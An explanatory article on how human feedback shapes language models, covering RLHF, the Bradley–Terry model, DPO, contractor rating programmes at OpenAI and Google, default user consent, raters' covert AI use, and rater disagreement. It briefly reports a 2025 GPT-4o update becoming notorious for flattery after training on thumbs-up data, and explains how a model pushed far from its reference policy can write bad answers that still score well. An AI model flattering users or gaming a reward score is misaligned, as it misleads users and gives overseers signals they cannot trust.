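# How feedback from many people shapes language models

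## How human judgements become a training signal

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability. Developers first train it to predict text from web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and some capacity for reasoning but has not been trained to answer people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using a prompt they picked for the purpose. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, for a short story in French about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, much as a web page of writing exercises might.

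Developers use human feedback to turn a language model into an assistant. Raters, who may be paid contractors or ordinary users of a product, judge what the model writes, for instance by choosing the better of two answers or pressing a thumbs-up button. Further training makes the kind of answer they favoured more likely. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pools the raters' choices into a single numerical score and trains the model to raise it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard sequence: a base model, written demonstrations, comparisons between answers, a reward model that predicts the comparisons, and reinforcement learning using the reward model. Researchers still argue over how faithfully the result represents the raters, and over whether the raters' judgements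 give a model knowledge or only bring out what it already had.

### From video clips to text

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using game-playing programs and simulated robots. The goal was to train these systems to do things that a person can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a good backflip. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie, or marked them as incomparable. One neural network learned to predict those judgements by assigning a reward to each moment of behaviour. Another network, which controlled the robot, learned by trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as it could. The person kept judging new clips as training went on. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an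 hour, a simulated robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

The learned reward made this practical. Reinforcement learning can need feedback on thousands of hours of behaviour, far more than people are willing to review, but Christiano and colleagues used human feedback on less than 1% of their system's behaviour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system performed nearly as well with 700 comparisons as it did with the true reward function. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in Qbert the program that learned from real human choices never beat the first level. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when giving absolute scores. Later work on language models has mostly used comparisons too.

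### Demonstrations and comparisons

From 2019, other researchers applied the method to text, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. Ouyang and colleagues then applied it to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, and the resulting model, InstructGPT, is the usual historical example.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They began by writing out good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors had also made up. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, a step that engineers call supervised fine-tuning. The model that came out of it has a second job later on, as the reference policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for anything that chooses actions, and here the action is an answer.)

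Demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and as Liu and colleagues point out, qualities such as politeness, tone or creativity have no single correct answer for the model to copy. People also find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The contractors therefore moved on to ranking the model's answers, between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, each of which is one preference comparison, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. There were about ten times as many comparisons as prompts. Usually only one contractor ranked each set of answers.

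The last stage used about 31,000 more customer prompts, with no human labels. During this stage, the raters' opinions affected the language model only through the reward model, which stood in for them.

### Fitting one score to many choices

To get from choices to a score, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

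$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer $y$, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the chance that a rater picks $y_1$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large gap in favour of $y_1$ gives close to 100%. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds that one will beat the other.

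Suppose 100 raters compare answers X and Y, and 73 prefer X. The fitted gap between the two scores is the value at which $\sigma$ equals 0.73, which is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. The data determine only this gap, so scores of 0.99 for X and 0 for Y fit exactly as well as 100.99 and 100. OpenAI therefore set the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The gap would be the same if each rater were unsure and had a 73% chance of choosing X, so this step loses the information about whether raters disagreed with each other.

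In practice the score comes from a neural network, the reward model. Developers take a language model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that produces one number. Training then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the collection of comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer that the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the collection. The loss is larger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. With the gap at 0.99, each of the 73 comparisons that X won has a loss of 0.31 (−ln 0.73), and each of the 27 that Y won has a loss of 1.31. A wider gap would lower the total loss on the 73 but raise the total on the 27 by more. A narrower gap would raise the total on the 73 by more than it lowered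 the total on the 27.

A single contractor made each ranking in InstructGPT's data, so no pair of answers had close to 100 votes. The reward model had to learn, across thousands of different prompts, what sort of answer tends to win, and apply that to answers no rater had seen. OpenAI's reward models predicted about 72% of their own raters' choices, roughly the rate at which the raters agreed with one another.

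### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the model. The goal of the whole exercise is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

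$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the reference policy's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and OpenAI used 0.02.

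The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in for human judgement. Its scores are reliable only for text that resembles the answers in its training data. If training for a higher score moves the language model far from such text, the model can produce bad answers that score well. The penalty also stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

This problem has an exact solution:

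$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$\pi^*$ is the best policy under the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Each answer's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescaled. Suppose the reference policy writes X 20% of the time and Y the other 80%. If X scores 0.99 higher and β is 1, X's probability relative to Y's grows by a factor of 2.7, and the new policy writes X about 40% of the time. Halving β raises that to about 64%, and at small values of β even a modest majority among raters can become near-certainty in the model. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its score. PPO only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows that the goal of training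 is to reweight answers the reference policy could already write.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples. Contractors also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the largest model used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training.

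The judges were mostly the same contractors who had supplied the training data, and they worked on the same kind of prompts. A separate group of contractors, who had contributed nothing to training, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which eases the concern that the result is circular. The experiment shows that the method moves a model a long way towards what a group of raters likes. It is weaker evidence about general ability, because scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation fell, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix ordinary pre-training text back into the last stage to reverse most of the decline.

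### The same objective without a reward model

RLHF is awkward to run. It keeps several large networks in play at once, and the language model has to write new answers all through training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this by reading the exact solution backwards. If a reward function determines the best policy, then a policy also determines the reward function for which it would be best:

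$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every answer the model could possibly write, which nobody can compute in practice. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. In the subtraction $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

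$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Every quantity in the formula is a probability that comes directly from the language model or the reference policy. In the example with β equal to 1, the probability of X rose from 20% to about 40% and that of Y fell from 80% to about 60%. The logarithms of the two ratios of new to old probability differ by 0.99, so the language model's own probabilities now encode the same gap in score that the reward model would have learned.

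Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The paper that introduced DPO tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The margins and the models are both small, so I would not conclude that DPO is the better method in general. The two methods share an objective but train on different data. DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new answers and can use prompts that no rater has seen. Both rely on the Bradley–Terry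 model, so DPO also loses any information about the raters that this model leaves out.

### Other kinds of feedback

The most common form of feedback is a choice between two answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, also describes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many chat products show beneath an answer. Each press rates a single answer, so it does not fit the Bradley–Terry loss, which compares two. Researchers have designed separate algorithms for such ratings, including Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. Some products also show users two answers and ask which is better. Depending on the application, the company may train on those choices or only use them to compare its models.

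Raters can also score a single answer, for example from one to five. Developers often turn these scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen lower one. In a related scheme, raters say how much better one answer is than the other. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this, but reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model, so strong and weak preferences counted equally.

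Written corrections carry more information per judgement. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method in which a person comments on an answer and the model writes several revisions based on the comment. A scoring function picks the revision that best takes the comment into account, and the model trains on the chosen revisions. This works only if the model can act on a comment. In a test that involved removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time, while the smallest, with about 350 million parameters, succeeded 1% of the time.

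A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines it as a set of criteria for a particular prompt, each covering one aspect of quality, such as factual correctness or tone. In that system, one model writes the rubric and another uses it to judge two answers, and training rewards both models when the verdict matches a recorded preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to long research reports. Its rubric writer is rewarded for correct formatting, for how well another model rates the rubric, and for ranking the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. Only the last of these rewards comes directly from human comparisons.

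### Human feedback beside automatic checks and AI graders

Some tasks don't require human judgement. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result, or run code against unit tests, and give a verifiable reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek built much of its reasoning model R1 this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, describes the stages. The first version, R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, without demonstrations. It reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. Training for the full R1 alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and added reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final phase, once the model's reasoning skills were established.

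Even those reward models relied less on raters than InstructGPT's did. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs generated by prompting an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. For the safety model, it used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under predefined guidelines.

DeepSeek went further with its next generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, but has dropped the conventional reward model for everything else. The language model itself now grades those answers using rubrics, and training improves its grading and its answering together. DeepSeek says that this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations" and gives better performance. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it covers only one company.

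DeepSeek appears to be moving away from large collections of human comparisons, but any percentage for the whole industry would be a guess. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. He also reports that professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular models, and that much of the other spending on human data now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do.

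People's judgements matter most for things a program cannot check, such as tone, politeness, creativity, the layout of a long report, and the point at which a request becomes too dangerous to answer. Interconnects' *How RLHF actually works*, an early practitioner's account, describes raters choosing between two coherent answers of several paragraphs each, normally on style. Raters easily catch silly formatting, repeated phrases, or a reply that ignores the previous message. An AI grader can take over much of this marking, but it has to get its standards from an outside source. R1's safety labels followed pre-existing guidelines, and the rubric writer for research reports learned what makes a good report from people's choices between pairs of reports.

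## Who gives the feedback and what they are asked to do

Paid contractors usually work for a developer through a staffing or outsourcing firm. Chatbot users rate answers while they chat. They also contribute without rating anything, because a developer can give their conversations to contractors to work on.

### OpenAI's contractors

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on leaked OpenAI documents, describes a project in which hundreds of paid contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. The contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads what a user wrote, which may be a whole conversation. A summary of the user's past requests sometimes appears above it, in some cases including where the user lives. The contractor writes down what they think the user wanted, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT replies. The rating scale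 runs from one to seven, according to *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of the investigation by the International Business Times.

The user is not there to ask, so the contractor has to guess what the user wanted and score each reply against that guess. Contractors also follow OpenAI's instructions. Cox quotes a guide that defines an excellent response as helpful, accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Reviewers mark replies down for flattery, emojis, a patronising tone, what the guidelines call "AI-speak", and describing the chatbot as a person. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "I know what that's like". Although the guide asks for accuracy, Tom's Hardware reports that Lily's reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts. A high score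 is therefore mainly evidence that a reply fits the request and has the right tone.

Lily is one of several projects. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a follow-up published a week later, cites an internal document according to which OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, compared with about 40 for InstructGPT. The larger number covers various kinds of work, so it is not a count of people who compare or score answers.

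The documents describe the tasks, the rules and the rough size of the workforce, but there is less evidence about pay and working conditions. One anonymous reviewer told 404 Media that the job pays over $50 an hour and is "very rote", and that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian account of the same investigation, the company Mercor organises the work through a recruitment firm, and the leaked material does not identify the model that OpenAI is training. Scores for several replies to one prompt could supply preference comparisons, but the public record does not show whether Lily scores are used this way.

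### Google's raters

Google's best-documented raters work for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former employees for the Guardian article *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*. According to the workers, GlobalLogic started with 25 "super raters" in 2023 and expanded the group to almost 2,000, most of them in the United States and working in English. Many had been teachers, and others were writers or had master's degrees in fine arts or doctorates in physics. Wages started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for super raters.

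One worker described the basic task as using guidelines to choose between two answers to a prompt, then rating each answer for violations. She also checked whether the answers were true and cited accurate sources. Another rater had 30 minutes per task at first, but after six months she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer, had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

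Raters were not always qualified to judge the answers they were given. In December 2024 Google told contractors working on its Gemini chatbot that they could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise, even prompts about health. Instead, it told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. If only the score goes into the training data, the note is lost. One super rater told Bansal that he had recently had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he had "no knowledge" of either subject.

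Workers said that rolling layoffs had reduced the GlobalLogic workforce to roughly 1,500 by September 2025. Later that month, Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* relayed reports of more job losses during a dispute with the workers.

Google disputes that these people train its models. It told Bansal that ratings are one of many data points that help it measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The raters thought they were teaching Gemini. Both accounts could be true, because ratings used only to choose between two versions of a model still influence what the public gets. The GlobalLogic evidence is more useful for understanding how people rate than how their ratings enter a reward model.

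### From cheap labels to paid experts

Early public attention to this workforce focused on Kenya. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had used workers there, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama, to label violent and abusive text for less than $2 an hour. Labelling text as harmful is a different job from comparing two answers, though both affect what a chatbot writes. According to LADbible, workers said that bonuses depended on speed and accuracy, and that earning them meant looking at more harmful content. OpenAI replied that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Sama ended the contract early, in 2022.

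Developers now also pay for education and professional skill. Nieman Lab found dozens of job advertisements from training-data companies, including Appen and Scale AI, that listed journalists as preferred candidates alongside editors and technical writers. Such workers are available partly because the job market is poor. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Darius Osborne, who could not get an entry-level newsroom job after university and took a job at Meta, checking AI-generated videos and prompts against quality standards. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs*, OpenAI has asked contractors not only for judgements but also for actual documents, spreadsheets and presentations, from which they must first remove confidential material.

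Skilled raters can catch errors that others would miss, but neither they nor the earlier pools of raters were chosen to represent the people who use chatbots. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats earlier figures on those pools: about half of OpenAI's crowd workers came from the Philippines and Bangladesh, with many aged 25 to 34, while Anthropic's were largely white. Each figure describes one company's hiring at one time, so neither can be assumed to describe the workforce of 2026. But they show how much a pool's make-up depends on which firm recruits it and where. Some researchers have tried to reduce this problem by building datasets with raters from many countries.

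### What the guidelines decide

Contractors' choices partly reflect their employer's preferences. Suppose that 60 of 100 contractors like emojis, but the guidelines require them to mark emojis down. If everyone follows the rule, all 100 will choose the reply without emojis when two replies are otherwise identical. A reward model trained on those choices learns to score emojis lower, and the data contain no record that most of the contractors liked them.

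The effect is easiest to see when a rule changes. Sawyer told Bansal that before February 2025, Gemini was not allowed to use racial slurs under any circumstances. After that, it could repeat a slur that the user had typed. Bansal saw a GlobalLogic document from that April with a similar rule. Repeating a user's hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material or lies was not a safety violation, as long as the model had not produced it independently. Google said that its hate speech policy had not changed. In December 2024, however, it had added an exception to its prohibited uses policy for cases where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. By the raters' account, the same person could have to give the same answer opposite labels a year apart. A developer that trained its reward model on both years' data would be teaching it two conflicting rules.

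At GlobalLogic, a second rater judged the same case, and if the two disagreed, they met to settle on an answer. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other". Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of labour, told Bansal that such collaboration can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result.

Developers have good reasons to set rules. Without them, the model would learn the personal tastes of whoever was hired to rate its answers, and raters would have no common standard for hard cases such as medical advice. A rule against flattery may also serve users better than their own immediate reactions do. The drawback is that "human preferences" then include company policy as well as opinion, and outsiders cannot separate the two unless they can read the guidelines. Lily's guidelines became public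 through a leak.

### Users who consent by default

The ChatGPT setting that lets OpenAI train on users' conversations is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, International Business Times reports, and off by default for business and educational customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Turning it off does not withdraw conversations that OpenAI already has. Deleting a chat may not withdraw it either, if a copy without the user's name is already in a dataset. Anthropic told 404 Media that people review its users' conversations only when the user's "Help improve our AI models" setting is on, and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses.

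Leaving a setting unchanged is weak evidence of agreement. Some of the people whose chats Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself, which suggests they did not expect a person to read them. 404 Media asked OpenAI whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. OpenAI did not answer directly, and after publication it pointed to a web page stating that humans may review content to "improve model performance".

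Contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI runs conversations through a program called Privacy Filter, meant to remove personal details. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers, particularly in short texts, and its guide instructs reviewers to escalate any personal information they find. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it generally limits what contractors see, but lets those on personalisation projects use certain personal information.

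These defaults also determine whose questions the model learns from. If most people keep them, much of the data will come from consumers and little from office workers with company accounts. OpenAI's request for documents from contractors' past jobs may help fill that gap.

Feedback buttons select people a second time, since most answers get no click at all. The companies hold the logs that would show who clicks, but simple arithmetic shows what can go wrong. Let *p* be the share of users who are satisfied with an answer, and let *c*₊ and *c*₋ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user will click. The share of clicks that are thumbs-up is then

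$$\frac{p\,c_+}{p\,c_+ + (1-p)\,c_-}$$

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied and 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 4% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The two buttons then get the same number of clicks, even though satisfied users outnumber dissatisfied users four to one.

This error alone would do little harm to training. If the two click rates are the same for every answer, an answer that satisfies more people still gets a higher share of thumbs-up, so the answers are ranked correctly even though the shares are wrong. The ranking can be wrong when some kinds of people click more than others. If a tenth of users click ten times as often as everyone else, they supply about 53% of the clicks, and a style they like can win even if the other nine-tenths prefer a different one. The ranking can also be wrong when an answer changes how likely people are to click, for instance by praising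 the reader. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 2025, which drew partly on thumbs-up data, became notorious for flattery. Lily's reviewers are now working against the same tendency under written rules.

### Raters who use AI, or stop trying

All of this assumes that a person does the rating. OpenAI's documents forbid contractors who check other contractors' work from using AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. They also forbid the checkers to use AI-detection software, which the documents describe as unreliable. Instead, the checkers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make future AI use harder to catch.

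Some contractors use AI despite the rule against it. Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, and two of them said that colleagues had lost their jobs for it. One of the three admitted to using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor said that its contracts prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. There is little doubt that dismissals happen, but it is unclear how common AI use is, because the claim that people do it "all the time" comes from one contractor.

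A 2026 report in New Scientist, also based on interviews, found something similar. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays its accounts from workers under the names Alice, Bob and Carol, but gives no measured rate of AI use. Alice said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against AI, and that she easily evaded them by telling the chatbot to avoid its usual style. Bob used AI against the rules, then was promoted to a job where he had to catch others doing so, partly by inspecting random screenshots of their desktops. Carol first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, because she feared losing the income if she made a mistake.

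The nearest measurements come from online surveys, where people also do short tasks for small payments. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin recruited 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025 for a questionnaire about drones and privacy, and recorded their keystrokes and pasting. Under 10% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific appeared to have used AI help for at least one open-ended answer, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. When the researchers asked a group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it. However, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of participants used AI after being asked not to. Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used a chatbot, and neither result is a rate for professional raters.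 Still, the gap between the two platforms suggests that recruitment and screening greatly affect how many people use AI.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers who use crowdsourcing, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen responses that they believed a language model had written. The share of crowdworkers who submit such responses could be much lower or higher. About one in seven of the 44 researchers had kept these responses in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

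DeepSeek, like some other developers, uses AI graders openly, and it knows which model did the grading and under what rubric. A company whose contractors secretly use a chatbot will record the chatbot's judgements as human, and may then use them to check whether its AI graders agree with people. Even partial help from a model affects the labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop? (2025)*, an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, people who saw a model's suggested labels worked no faster but felt more confident, and their answers moved towards the model's. A model tested against those labels then looked far more accurate than it did against labels from people working alone.

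Carelessness and sabotage are different problems. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. They also doubted that it made much difference, given how many other people were rating. The example of 100 raters, 73 of whom preferred answer X to answer Y, shows when that doubt is justified. Suppose that 20 of the 100, who would otherwise have voted like the rest, behave in one of these ways:

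| What the 20 raters do | Share choosing X | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rate honestly | 73% | 0.99 |
| Choose at random | 68% | 0.77 |
| Pick the answer they think is worse | 64% | 0.57 |
| Copy a chatbot that favours Y | 58% | 0.34 |

Raters who choose at random shrink the gap between X and Y, but X stays ahead unless everyone chooses at random. Saboteurs would have to make up more than half the pool to put Y ahead. Raters who all copy a chatbot that favours Y would need to make up only about 32%, because they all make the same error. If the chatbot favoured X, the gap would grow, and the raters would seem to agree more than they really did.

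Copying is also the hardest of these to spot from the votes. Punctuation and repeated words can reveal that a chatbot wrote a critique, but *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that a label or choice has no style for a detector to analyse. The paper proposes scoring workers on how much information their answers contain beyond what a language model could have supplied. This gives no extra credit to a rater who copies a chatbot, but it also gives none to a rater who reads both answers carefully and happens to agree with the chatbot every time.

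## How consistent the judgements are

Raters who work carefully and without a chatbot still disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Two people tossing coins would agree on 50%, so the contractors got a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Statisticians express this as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

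$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.73 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.46$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would give.

An agreement rate of 73% can arise in different ways. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each contractor independently picks it 84% of the time. Two contractors then agree on 73% of pairs, because both are right or both are wrong. The rate would also be 73% if all contractors agreed on 46% of pairs and picked at random on the rest. More training could reduce mistakes, but it would do little if contractors had no reason to prefer either answer on more than half the pairs.

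For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously released only combined ones. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether their preference was strong or slight. In HelpSteer2, from the chip company Nvidia, three to five raters scored each answer from one to five, and the researchers converted the scores for 12,000 pairs into preferences. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. This version of kappa counts strong opposite preferences as worse disagreements than slight ones, so the figures are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 0.46. Excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters favoured opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

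### Why two raters choose differently

Raters sometimes make mistakes. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an algorithm from number theory, and one answer wrongly gave the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics could easily choose that answer.

The prompt may also be ambiguous. For example, a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's virtues and another displayed a command line, and each fits a sensible reading of the request.

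Raters can understand a prompt the same way and still want different responses. For example, when asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one model rejected the idea and another listed methods. People who disagree about how to treat animals, or about what a chatbot should help with, will also disagree about these answers.

Finally, both answers may be fine. For a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. A rater who would accept either answer still has to pick one, and may choose based on length.

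Zhang and colleagues classified samples of the disagreements by hand. Some disagreements had several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
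| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |

Errors caused only a minority of the disagreements. The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the three researchers who checked the categories agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6.

### What the label leaves out

Suppose again that 73 of 100 raters choose X over Y. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the number of raters who chose each answer, so the fitted gap is 0.99 whatever the reason for the split. Perhaps all 100 would prefer X on reflection, but 27 misread it. Perhaps the prompt has two meanings and 73 people took it the same way. Perhaps 73 want the model to answer a risky question and 27 want it to refuse. Or perhaps all 100 like both answers, and 73 picked X because it is shorter.

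A developer would want the model to give X if the 27 had made mistakes, and perhaps to ask a clarifying question if the prompt was ambiguous. The developer would need a policy if the raters' values differed, and would have no reason to train the model towards either answer if both were fine. Training on the label alone pushes the model towards X by the same amount in all four cases.

A reward model is trained on thousands of prompts, so it could in principle learn which kinds of answer divide people and give those answers closer scores. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models do this poorly. They trained one to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores and measured the average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair. The gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, it was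 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than for a tie. Training on every rater's label separately did not fix the problem.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Asking the same raters again can rule out some explanations for a 73–27 split between X and Y. If each of the 100 raters has a 73% chance of choosing X every time, a rater's two answers will match about 61% of the time. If 73 raters firmly prefer X and 27 firmly prefer Y, nearly all repeated answers will match.

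Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many labels do not record a preference. They draw on 60 years of survey research, including a study in which many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political questions when asked again months later. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes because the people giving them have no opinion but answer anyway. People can also construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, and may construct a different one next time.

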